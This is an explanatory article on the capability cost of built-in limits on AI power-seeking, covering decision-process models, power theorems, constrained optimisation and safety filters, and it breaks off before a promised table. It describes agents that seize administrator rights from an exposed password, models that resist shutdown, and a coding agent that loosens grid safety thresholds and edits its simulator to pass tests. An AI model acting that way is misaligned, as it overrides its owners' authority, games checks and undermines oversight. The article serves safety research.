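# The capability cost of architectural limits on power-seeking in AI agents

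## Power-seeking, architectural limits and how a capability cost is measured

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking one action after another, choosing each based on what came before. Many of today's agents run commands on real computers. Some things that help an agent finish a task, such as a password or a way to keep running after someone tries to switch it off, also give it more control than its owners intended. *Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep control beyond what the owners authorised. Engineers can ask an agent not to seek power, or they can build it so that it can't or so that it gains nothing by trying. A built-in restriction of this kind is an *architectural limit*. Its *capability cost* is how much worse the agent performs its tasks with the limit than without it. The size of that cost depends a good deal on how people measure it.

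### An agent that could become an administrator

A software agent with an ordinary user account on a company's server might be asked to fix a nightly report that has stopped running. If the cause is a system setting that only an administrator can change, the agent could ask a human administrator to change it and wait. It could also read an administrator's password from an unprotected configuration file, log in, and change the setting immediately.

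The usual mathematical model for such a situation is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ. A state must include everything about the past that is relevant to the future, a requirement that *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the Markov property. The state of the server therefore includes the rights the agent currently holds, and logging in as administrator moves the agent to a state from which it can do more.

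A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The model has no special rule for the administrator login, so an optimal policy uses it if doing so raises the expected return.

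*Power* here means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its present situation (the next section gives the formal definition). Administrator rights are an example, because they help an agent repair a report, delete one, or use the server for a quite different job. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and that these tendencies will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". Nick Bostrom's 2012 version of the idea is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026) quotes and criticises this version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Pursuing such an aim for the sake of a further goal is *instrumental behaviour*, and power-seeking is one kind.

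Researchers disagree about how far the thesis holds in general. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests it with decision theory and finds more specific biases, such as a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so a means that serves one goal may not serve the whole set. The server agent example holds either way, because the agent's goal is to repair the report quickly and the password plainly helps.

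### Where a limit can sit

One place for such a limit is the action channel, the path between the agent's choice and its effect on the world. On the server, this could be a gate that rejects any login other than the agent's own. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts these mechanisms into masking, which offers the agent only permitted actions; replacement, which swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one; and projection, which shifts a forbidden action to a nearby permitted one. For language-model agents, the action is usually a call to a software tool. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes Progent, a system whose rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code checks each call against those rules before the call runs, without relying on a model's judgement. This guarantees only that the call satisfies the rules, which it can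 do even when the evidence that justified it is out of date.

A limit can also be built into the runtime. A *runtime monitor* watches the whole running system and hands control to a simpler *fallback controller* when a safety condition is about to fail. The server's monitor might track the rights the agent accumulates over an afternoon of individually harmless calls. When the total passes a set threshold, the monitor suspends the session and starts a script that can only open a ticket for a human.

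The remaining place for a limit is the training objective, where designers change what the agent is rewarded for so that extra rights bring it no benefit. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) comes close to the server example. It combines supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) with reinforcement learning (training by reward) so that agents stay with low-privilege tools, tolerate temporary failures, and escalate only as a last resort. Such an agent can still use the password, and nothing else prevents it from doing so if its training fails to carry over to a new situation.

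An instruction may work perfectly well, but it is weaker than any of these because it is only more text for the agent to take into account. Thorstad recounts experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned models that continuing a task would trigger their own shutdown. A prompt telling the models to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Another team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. No wording guarantees the same result with the next model or in the next situation.

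The distinction is less clear in commercial products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that these products tend to offer AI guardrails, in which a model judges what to allow, as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Such a guardrail sits in the action channel, but its judgments are predictions, and some will be wrong.

### The "alignment tax"

The term "alignment tax", meaning what is given up to make an AI system safe, has been in use since at least 2019. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a talk that August by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Aligning a system means, roughly, making it try to do what people want. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page lists an earlier piece by Yudkowsky, from 2017, on the development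 time that alignment adds. It also gives Christiano's two responses, which are to get developers to accept the tax or to reduce it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page gives "safety tax" as a synonym and describes two extremes, No Tax, where there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, and Max Tax, where the aligned system is useless.

These early uses cover money and time as well as performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike separates them into lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment. Only lost performance is a capability cost.

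When researchers measured the performance tax, they found that it was sometimes negative, meaning that performance improved. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put 4,600 words of example conversations before each request. Small models got worse at other tasks, while large ones did about as well as before. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that its team had mitigated most of the losses from training on human judgements, and warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found severe taxes in smaller models and "alignment bonuses" in models of 13 and 52 billion parameters. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used the phrase "negative alignment tax" for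 a method that rewards each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, though its evidence came only from mathematics.

The positive tax reappeared in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the model s1.1-32B to refuse harmful requests and measured its average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks. With one safety dataset, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.3% and harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8%. With another, accuracy fell to 32.5% and harmful answers to 0.8%. The training was supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusals, which is not an architectural limit because it neither blocked any action nor removed any reward for gaining power.

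Most of the percentages in this literature also concern chatbots that decline dangerous requests, so they are very little help in estimating the effect of denying a server agent a password. The measurement problems apply in both cases.

### Splitting the cost into parts

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) separates *competence*, whether an action accomplishes what the user intended, from *restraint*, whether it stays within the authority the agent was given. A capability cost is competence lost in enforcing restraint. Some invented numbers for the server example help show where that loss occurs. A repaired report is worth 10, each hour of delay subtracts 1, and there is no discounting. The agent may use no rights beyond its own, and a crude gate enforces this rule by blocking every command or message containing the word "administrator".

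| Quantity | What happens | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $V^*$, the best unrestricted policy | The agent uses the password and fixes the setting at once | 10 |
| $V^*_{\text{rule}}$, the best policy that obeys the rule | It asks an administrator and waits two hours | 8 |
| $V^*_{\text{mechanism}}$, the best policy the gate allows | The gate blocks the request too, so the agent spends four hours rewriting the report's script | 6 |
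| $V_{\text{trained}}$, the policy that training found | The agent does the same, but takes five hours on average | 5 |

The total loss, measured from the ideal, is then

$$V^* - V_{\text{trained}} = (V^* - V^*_{\text{rule}}) + (V^*_{\text{rule}} - V^*_{\text{mechanism}}) + (V^*_{\text{mechanism}} - V_{\text{trained}})$$

or 5 = 2 + 2 + 1. The first bracket is the *constraint cost*, which no design can avoid. It can't be negative, because every policy that obeys the rule is also open to the unrestricted agent, and adding options never lowers the best available return. It can be zero, if some permitted route is as good as the forbidden one.

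The second bracket is the *conservatism cost*, the return lost when the gate blocks a polite request that the rule allowed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a similar quantity for a policy gate between an agent and the operating system, which wrongly denied 11.1% of legitimate actions. This rate doesn't measure lost return, because an agent may complete the task another way with no loss, or a single denial may make the whole task fail.

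This bracket can be negative if the gate misses some password logins, because the agent can then do better than the rule permits. The gate's failure therefore makes the capability loss look smaller. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports a case of this in chatbots. The model Qwen3 seemed to lose little capability from its safety training in several languages other than English because the safety behaviour often didn't engage in those languages. A measure of capability loss therefore needs a measure of safety beside it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise interprets the alignment-tax evidence as a reason to measure the two together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

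The last bracket is the *learning cost*. Training did not find the best behaviour that the gate allows, and better training could recover the difference. Chatbot results suggest that this part can be large. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a training method that kept most losses on general benchmarks within 1%, and the worst at 2.67%, with safety scores comparable to those of rival methods. Most of the rivals did significant damage to mathematics and coding. If similar safety is available at so much lower a price, most of what the rivals lost was never the price of safety. (For a limit in the training objective, where nothing blocks the agent, $V^*_{\text{mechanism}}$ is the task return of whichever policy the altered objective ranks highest.)

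An experiment almost never observes $V^*$. It compares the restricted agent with a real unrestricted one, which has faults of its own:

$$V_{\text{baseline}} - V_{\text{trained}} = (V^* - V_{\text{trained}}) - (V^* - V_{\text{baseline}})$$

The final bracket is the baseline's shortfall. If the unrestricted server agent averages 9, the measured cost is 4. If the agent often breaks other settings once it has administrator rights and has to repair them, it might average only 4. The measured cost would then be −1, and the gate would appear to improve the agent, even though the constraint cost is still 2.

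Something like this happens in practice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that deterministic checks on an agent's actions raised its task success, because they stopped calls that would have silently corrupted the system's state and left the task beyond rescue. An optimal agent would not have made those calls, so the checks recovered part of the baseline's shortfall. The gain is real for anyone who has to deploy that agent. It doesn't show that the rule would cost a better agent nothing. (A gate that also supplied new information, such as helpful error messages, would change the decision problem itself, and the comparison would need a new $V^*$.)

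### Choices that change the measured number

The measured cost depends most on the choice of baseline. A common formula, used in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, so an improvement appears as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only losses, so any improvement becomes a tax of zero. Neither formula refers to the best achievable score. Yoon and colleagues note that comparing one safety-trained model across languages mixes the capability lost to safety training with the model's weaker grasp of some languages, so they compare each model with a copy that no longer has the refusal behaviour. For the server agent, the baseline could be an agent trained without the gate, or one trained with the gate and then tested without it. The second has never practised with administrator rights, so using it will probably make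 the gate's capability cost look smaller.

The choice of test tasks matters nearly as much. If every task can be solved from a user account, a limit on administrator rights will seem to have almost no effect on capability. Similarly, ordinary harmless requests rarely trigger a chatbot's safety behaviour, so Yoon and colleagues used harmless requests that look dangerous. On two of their three test sets, the safety-trained models refused barely more often than the unrestricted copies, but their answers were less useful, mainly because they were less informative. Counting refusals would have missed this loss of usefulness, and counting blocked commands could miss a similar loss in an agent.

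The measured capability cost also depends on the training budget. A permitted route is often longer than the forbidden one and takes more training to find, so equal training can leave the restricted agent further from its own best performance. More training reduces the learning cost but not the constraint cost. The training recipe can even determine whether a study finds a loss or a gain. SafeChain, which introduced the milder of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, had reported that training on that dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

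A drop in score also has to be compared with how far the original score was above chance. On a two-way test where guessing earns 50%, a five-point drop from 55% wipes out all measurable skill, while the same drop from 95% removes a ninth of it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) therefore divides each loss by the original score above chance. In its results for the model Gemma 4, post-training lowers raw scores by 11.27 points in languages with a middling amount of training text and by 7.53 in those with the least, but the second group started close to chance, so its scores could not fall much further. Leike instead proposes measuring the extra computation that an aligned model needs to regain its old score. If the model must always make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This unit works for a learning cost but not when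 a gate has closed the only route to the goal, because more attempts won't open it.

Finally, a score can average over every outcome or only some of them. Thorstad discusses agents that collect coins in a small grid, where pressing a button gives them extra time. An agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs will sometimes press the button and sometimes not. It can score perfectly if it is judged against the most coins it could have collected in the time it ended up with. But on average it collects fewer coins than an ordinary agent that always presses the button, and the gap has no upper bound because the extra time can be worth any number of coins. Similarly, a server gate that stopped half of all repairs would appear not to reduce capability if the experimenters scored only the repairs it let through.

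## When a restriction must reduce performance

Better engineering can reduce two of the three parts of a capability cost, but not the constraint cost. For a single task, the constraint cost is zero exactly when at least one optimal policy obeys the rule.

To prove this, let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, $\Pi_{\text{rule}}$ the subset that obeys the rule, and $V(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$. Assume that each set contains a best policy. (In a finite MDP with discounting, this holds whenever the rule simply bans certain actions in certain states.) The best policy that obeys the rule also belongs to $\Pi$, so

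$$V^*_{\text{rule}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{rule}}} V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) = V^*$$

and removing policies never raises the optimum. If some optimal policy obeys the rule, then $V^*_{\text{rule}}$ is at least that policy's return, which is $V^*$, so the two are equal. Conversely, if the two are equal, then the best policy that obeys the rule earns $V^*$, which makes it an optimal policy.

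The number of policies that a rule removes plays no part in this. A rule can eliminate nearly every policy for free if it leaves one optimal policy standing, and a rule that eliminates a single policy can be expensive if that policy was much better than the rest. (The next section covers a related theorem about safety filters.)

The proof holds the environment fixed. It also uses the same measure of return on both sides, which matters when the reward is wrong.

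### What administrator rights are worth

Suppose the server agent from the previous section receives a reward of 10 for repairing the report and nothing for failing. If it acts directly from its own account, it succeeds with probability 0.8, so its expected return is 8.0. Taking administrator rights first uses one step, which multiplies the later reward by a discount factor of 0.98, but raises the probability of success to 0.95. The expected return is then 0.98 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.31. The optimal policy is therefore to take the rights, and banning this lowers the expected return by 1.31, or 14%.

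If the direct route has some other probability of success, $p$, the ban costs $10 \times \max(0,\; 0.931 - p)$. Three cases show how much this varies:

| Chance that acting directly succeeds | Return from acting directly | Return from taking rights first | Cost of a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.31 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 9.31 | 1.31 (14%) |
| 0 | 0 | 9.31 | 9.31 (100%) |

The ban does not reduce performance when acting directly already succeeds 95% of the time, because an optimal agent would leave the rights alone anyway. If the direct route never works, the ban reduces the agent's success rate to zero. The agent also gains most from breaking the rule in that case, and a later section covers what language-model agents do when honest routes fail.

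So the same ban on the same agent can reduce its return by anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the gap between the best permitted route and the best forbidden one. Designers can often narrow that gap by adding a permitted route. Suppose an administrator always grants the agent's request for the rights but takes five steps to answer. The return is then $0.98^5 \times 0.95 \times 10 \approx 8.59$, so banning the agent from taking the rights itself reduces the return by 0.72 instead of 1.31. If the answer takes more than eight steps, the agent does better to act directly and accept the 20% risk of failure.

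### Limits that allow some use

A ban is the extreme case of a limit. The *constrained Markov decision process*, whose standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, covers the whole range. It adds a cost to the ordinary MDP and a cap $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$P(d) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

For the server, let $C(\pi)$ be the expected number of times per report that the agent takes administrator rights. A cap of $d = 0$ bans the agent from taking them, and $P(d)$ is the best return it can achieve when the cap is $d$.

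$P(d)$ never decreases as $d$ rises, because a looser cap only adds policies. It is also concave, which means that each further loosening is worth no more than the one before. The proof by Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state:

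$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The return and the cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a mixture of theirs in any chosen proportion. (One can picture an agent that tosses a weighted coin before it starts to decide which of the two policies to follow.) Mixing the best policy under a cap $d_1$ half and half with the best policy under a cap $d_2$ gives a policy whose cost is at most the average of the two caps and whose return is the average of the two returns. The best policy under the average cap must do at least as well, which is what it means for the best return to be concave in the cap.

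In practice, an agent under a cap uses its allowance where it gains the most. Suppose the three kinds of report in the table above are equally common and the agent can tell them apart.

| Cap on uses per report | What the best policy does | Average return | Gain per extra use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Never takes the rights | 5.83 | |
| 1/3 | Takes them when the direct route never works | 8.94 | 9.31 |
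| 2/3 | Also takes them when it works 80% of the time | 9.37 | 1.31 |
| 1 | The same as under a cap of 2/3 | 9.37 | 0 |

A total ban reduces the return here by 3.54, or 38% of the unrestricted return. A cap of one use in three reports reduces it by 0.44, or less than 5%.

The last column is the slope of $P(d)$, and it equals the *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$. To see why, replace the cap with a fine of $\lambda$ for each use and let the agent maximise

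$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)$$

Any policy that respects the cap has $C(\pi) \le d$, so the second term never lowers its score. The maximum of $L$ is therefore at least $P(d)$, whatever the fine. Paternain and colleagues prove that with the right fine it is exactly $P(d)$, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the cap. The right fine is the rate at which $P(d)$ falls as the cap is lowered. Lowering the cap from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces $P(d)$ by 1.31 × 0.1, or about 0.13, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces $P(d)$ by about 0.93.

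*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this result that learning under a constraint is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. A fixed fine can still fail to produce the intended behaviour. Under a cap of 0.5, the best policy takes the rights on half of the reports where acting directly works 80% of the time. At a fine of exactly 1.31, the agent is indifferent about those reports. If the fine is slightly higher, it never takes the rights on them, and if the fine is slightly lower, it always does.

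The same mathematics applies to power-seeking if we count administrator logins instead of collisions. But the cap applies to an average, and an agent that behaves perfectly on 999 reports and takes permanent control of the server on the thousandth averages only 0.001 uses per report. For irreversible gains of power, designers will usually want a cap of zero. Because of concavity, the last step down to zero reduces performance the most per unit. The guarantee about the multiplier also no longer holds at zero, because it requires a policy that stays strictly below the cap, and no policy can take the rights fewer than zero times. In this example a fine above 9.31 still deters the agent completely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that every problem has such a fine.

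### Power as an average over goals

None of this needed a definition of power. The rights had a price because they helped with particular reports. The case for expecting agents to seek power is about goals in general, and its best-known formal version is Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their definition of the power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

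The power of a state $s$ is the average, over reward functions $R$ drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, of the best return an agent could get from $s$ if $R$ were its goal. The return excludes the reward for being in $s$ now, which the agent can no longer influence, and the average is rescaled to a figure per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

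If a limit removes one of the two places, the agent loses 1/6 per step on average, a quarter of its power. It loses nothing under the half of reward functions that favor the remaining place, and 1/3 per step on average under the other half. A loss of power is thus a constraint cost averaged over many possible goals, and the cost for any one goal can be far from that average.

Any reward function can be turned into others by shuffling which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent can enter one of two regions, and the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. Turner and colleagues prove that entering the larger region is optimal for at least as many of these shuffles as entering the smaller one. The idea is that each shuffle that makes entering the smaller region optimal has a partner, with the rewards of the matching states swapped, that makes entering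 the larger one optimal. For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, a related result applies to the places where an agent can settle for good. Shutdown is only one such place, so if there are several others, avoiding it is optimal for most shuffles.

The proofs assume a finite MDP, an agent that sees the full state, an optimal policy and an environment with the right symmetries. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli relax the optimality assumption and consider agents that choose randomly or learn from experience.

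If every optimal policy for a reward function takes the powerful option, banning that option must reduce performance on that reward function. The theorem suggests that this is common, but it covers only how many reward functions favour the option, not by how much, so the loss could be tiny in every case. A more powerful state also isn't always favoured by more goals. In one of the paper's examples, the more powerful of two states has a power of 3/4 against 2/3, yet going there is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

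### When power helps with every goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses finite decision trees instead of an MDP. An agent's power is the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. Tarsney assumes that no outcome gets special treatment, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost surely prefers some outcomes to others.

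If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it, though some agents will be indifferent. If the smaller set of lotteries lies entirely in the interior of the larger set, the agent almost surely chooses the larger and will accept some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to expanding an agent's options in this way.

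The same geometry shows when a limit must reduce performance on every task. If all the lotteries still available under the limit lie in the interior of the original set, then every agent that prefers some outcomes to others loses expected utility. If even one of them lies on the original boundary, there is some goal for which the limit does not reduce expected utility. The ban on administrator logins leaves such a lottery available, because an agent whose only aim is to leave the report alone can do so with certainty from its own account.

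Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover them all and still predict what a random agent will choose. The proof uses four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that cares only about one perfect outcome gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. A rule against entering A therefore lowers the first agent's expected utility by 1/6 and doesn't affect the second agent.

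Tarsney concludes that power predicts behaviour best when an agent has a realistic chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because having such power is better than almost any alternative for almost any goal. Power predicts much less in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking it is risky and closes off other good options. Performance losses from restrictions should follow the same pattern. A rule that denies an agent near-total control of its environment reduces performance on nearly every goal, at least in principle, while the loss from denying it one set of rights on one server depends on the job.

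### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that people often merge. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that things such as resources would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

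Goal Realization bears on the size of the constraint cost, and Goal Pursuit bears on whether the limit ever changes what the agent does. If an unrestricted server agent is unwilling to use other people's passwords, it acts directly and earns 8.0. Adding the ban changes nothing, so an experiment would find no capability cost. The rights are still worth 1.31, so the agent falls short of the optimum by that amount with or without the ban.

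Thorstad's evidence that language models have such scruples is thin. It includes a conversation in which GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and declined to give everyone tumours for research. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish.

The objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem are stronger. Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown differs from setting out to disempower anyone, and that power in their sense is equally useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled reward functions favour going there. Either designers can easily fix the danger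 by luring agents into Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike, which would make counting states a poor guide to begin with. The capability cost of a limit on a particular task doesn't have this weakness, because an agent rewarded only for repairing reports gains nothing in Dreamland. Adding Dreamland therefore leaves the capability cost of the ban on administrator rights at 1.31, although it can greatly change the power of the agent's position.

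The last objection is that shuffled goals are not the agent's goals. Thorstad describes an agent that can shut down, which it values at 3, or enter one of two rooms whose best states it values at 2 and 1. A rule against avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce this agent's performance. Some shuffles of its values assign 1 to shutdown and 3 to a state in one of the rooms, and an agent with those values would lose 2 per step under the same rule. But this agent doesn't have those values, and the theorem doesn't show that its training could easily have produced them.

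For a known task, this objection seems decisive, because the performance loss depends only on the reward for that task. An average over goals is more relevant to a general-purpose agent that will do thousands of different jobs. Even then, the average should be over the jobs people will actually give it, because most shuffles of the rewards on a server correspond to things nobody wants done.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answer the objection. They consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, and then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it could settle in any of $n$ other states, it would do better by avoiding shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of those goals, or 90% if there were nine such states. The result depends on many simplifying assumptions: the agent learns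 a goal, the goal is a random draw from the compatible set, rewards are never negative, the agent gives great weight to the future, and it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Thorstad doubts the assumption of a random draw.

If the result holds, it suggests that a limit would reduce performance very little. A rule that applies only in states the agent never visited in training can't lower its return in training. In the new situation, the rule blocks what most of the goals compatible with its training favour, but the owner wanted only one of those goals and loses nothing if the agent does worse on the others.

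### When the reward is wrong

When the reward an agent maximises differs from what its owner wants, limiting the agent can improve the performance the owner cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective, the *proxy*, includes only some of them. Because resources are finite, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

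Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure than well-being. For illustration, suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6 and can't fall below zero.

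| | Proxy (revenue and engagement) | True value (all four) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 4 | 16 |
| The agent maximises the proxy freely | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| The agent maximises the proxy but can't change diversity or well-being | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| The best state for the designers | 10 | 20 |

Without a limit, the agent reduces diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement, and leaves its designers worse off than when it started. An agent with the limit uses only the spare resources, and its designers end up close to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage from optimisation without a limit can be unbounded. This holds, roughly, when any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

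These results are consistent with the proof at the start of the section. The limit lowered the best achievable proxy score from 14.1 to 7.5 and the best achievable true value from 20 to 19.5. The true value of the policy chosen to maximise the proxy rose from 14.1 to 19.5, which the proof allows because it only requires that this value not exceed the overall best of 20. The limit therefore recovered part of the baseline's shortfall described in the previous section, but an agent that maximised true value would have lost 0.5 in true value under it.

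This limit protected exactly the attributes that the proxy left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think this is hard to do in practice, because those attributes are numerous and largely unknown. A ban on administrator rights, for example, protects only what those rights would let the agent change. They also show that combining such protection with regular human updates to the proxy leads to the best possible state, as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the updates. A limit on power-seeking could help prevent such interference.

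Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar result by limiting how hard the agent optimises. Their baseline is the best policy available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. This policy is harmless and nearly useless. They prove that a highly capable agent will do worse than this baseline unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same cluster. They then penalise the agent for straying too far from the baseline. Some combination of proxy and penalty strength lets the agent beat the baseline, however little information the designer can supply, provided that some of the baseline policies really are better than others.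 They call this Goldilocks' Law. The law doesn't identify the right strength, and they acknowledge that constraining an agent also limits the value it can produce.

Marklund and colleagues give an example that is close to a limit on permissions. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Denying it write access to the thresholds and the simulator would lower its reward and make a catastrophic blackout less likely. They point out that designers can nearly always block a particular failure after finding it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

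## Safety filters in control theory

The rules in the previous section dealt with single actions, such as taking administrator rights. Engineers who control aircraft, cars and robots usually face rules that are harder to enforce, because an action can make a breach unavoidable several seconds before the breach happens. Their standard solution is a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a forbidden state. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, in the long run, an ideal filter reduces performance no more than the rule itself does. Real filters fall short of the ideal in several ways, and it is hard to say what an ideal filter against power-seeking would forbid.

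### Stopping before the wall

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains filters with the example of a car driving straight at a wall. The forbidden set contains every state in which the car has hit the wall. A filter that acted only after the car reached this set would be useless. A car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

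The filter therefore works with the *maximal safe set*, the set of all states from which the car can avoid the forbidden set forever. From any state in this set, the car has at least one action that keeps it there. Suppose the car is $d$ metres from the wall, approaches at $v$ metres per second, and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Stopping takes $v^2/10$ metres, so the maximal safe set consists of the states where $10d - v^2 \ge 0$. At 10 metres from the wall, the highest safe speed is 10 m/s.

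At each control step, the filter reads the current state and the action proposed by the driver or learned policy, and predicts the state that would result. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action that keeps the car in the set, which here means braking hard. A filter is *least restrictive* if it uses the maximal safe set and steps in only when the proposed action would take the car out of it. The filter needs no information about the task, so the same one works whether the car is making deliveries or racing.

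### The barrier condition

Full braking at the last possible moment is unpleasant for passengers and hard on the brakes. A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual. It is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. On the edge it may not fall at all, so the state can't cross. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem called a *quadratic program*:

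$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The policy proposes the action $u_{\text{des}}$, $U$ is the set of actions the machine can physically carry out, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the permitted action closest to $u_{\text{des}}$.

For the car, take $h = 10d - v^2$ and let $a$ be its acceleration towards the wall. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed grows at rate $a$, so $\dot h = -10v - 2va = -2v(5 + a)$. If $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ for some constant $\kappa$, the condition becomes

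$$a \le \frac{\kappa h}{2v} - 5$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The table gives the car's actual acceleration under two barrier filters and a least restrictive filter.

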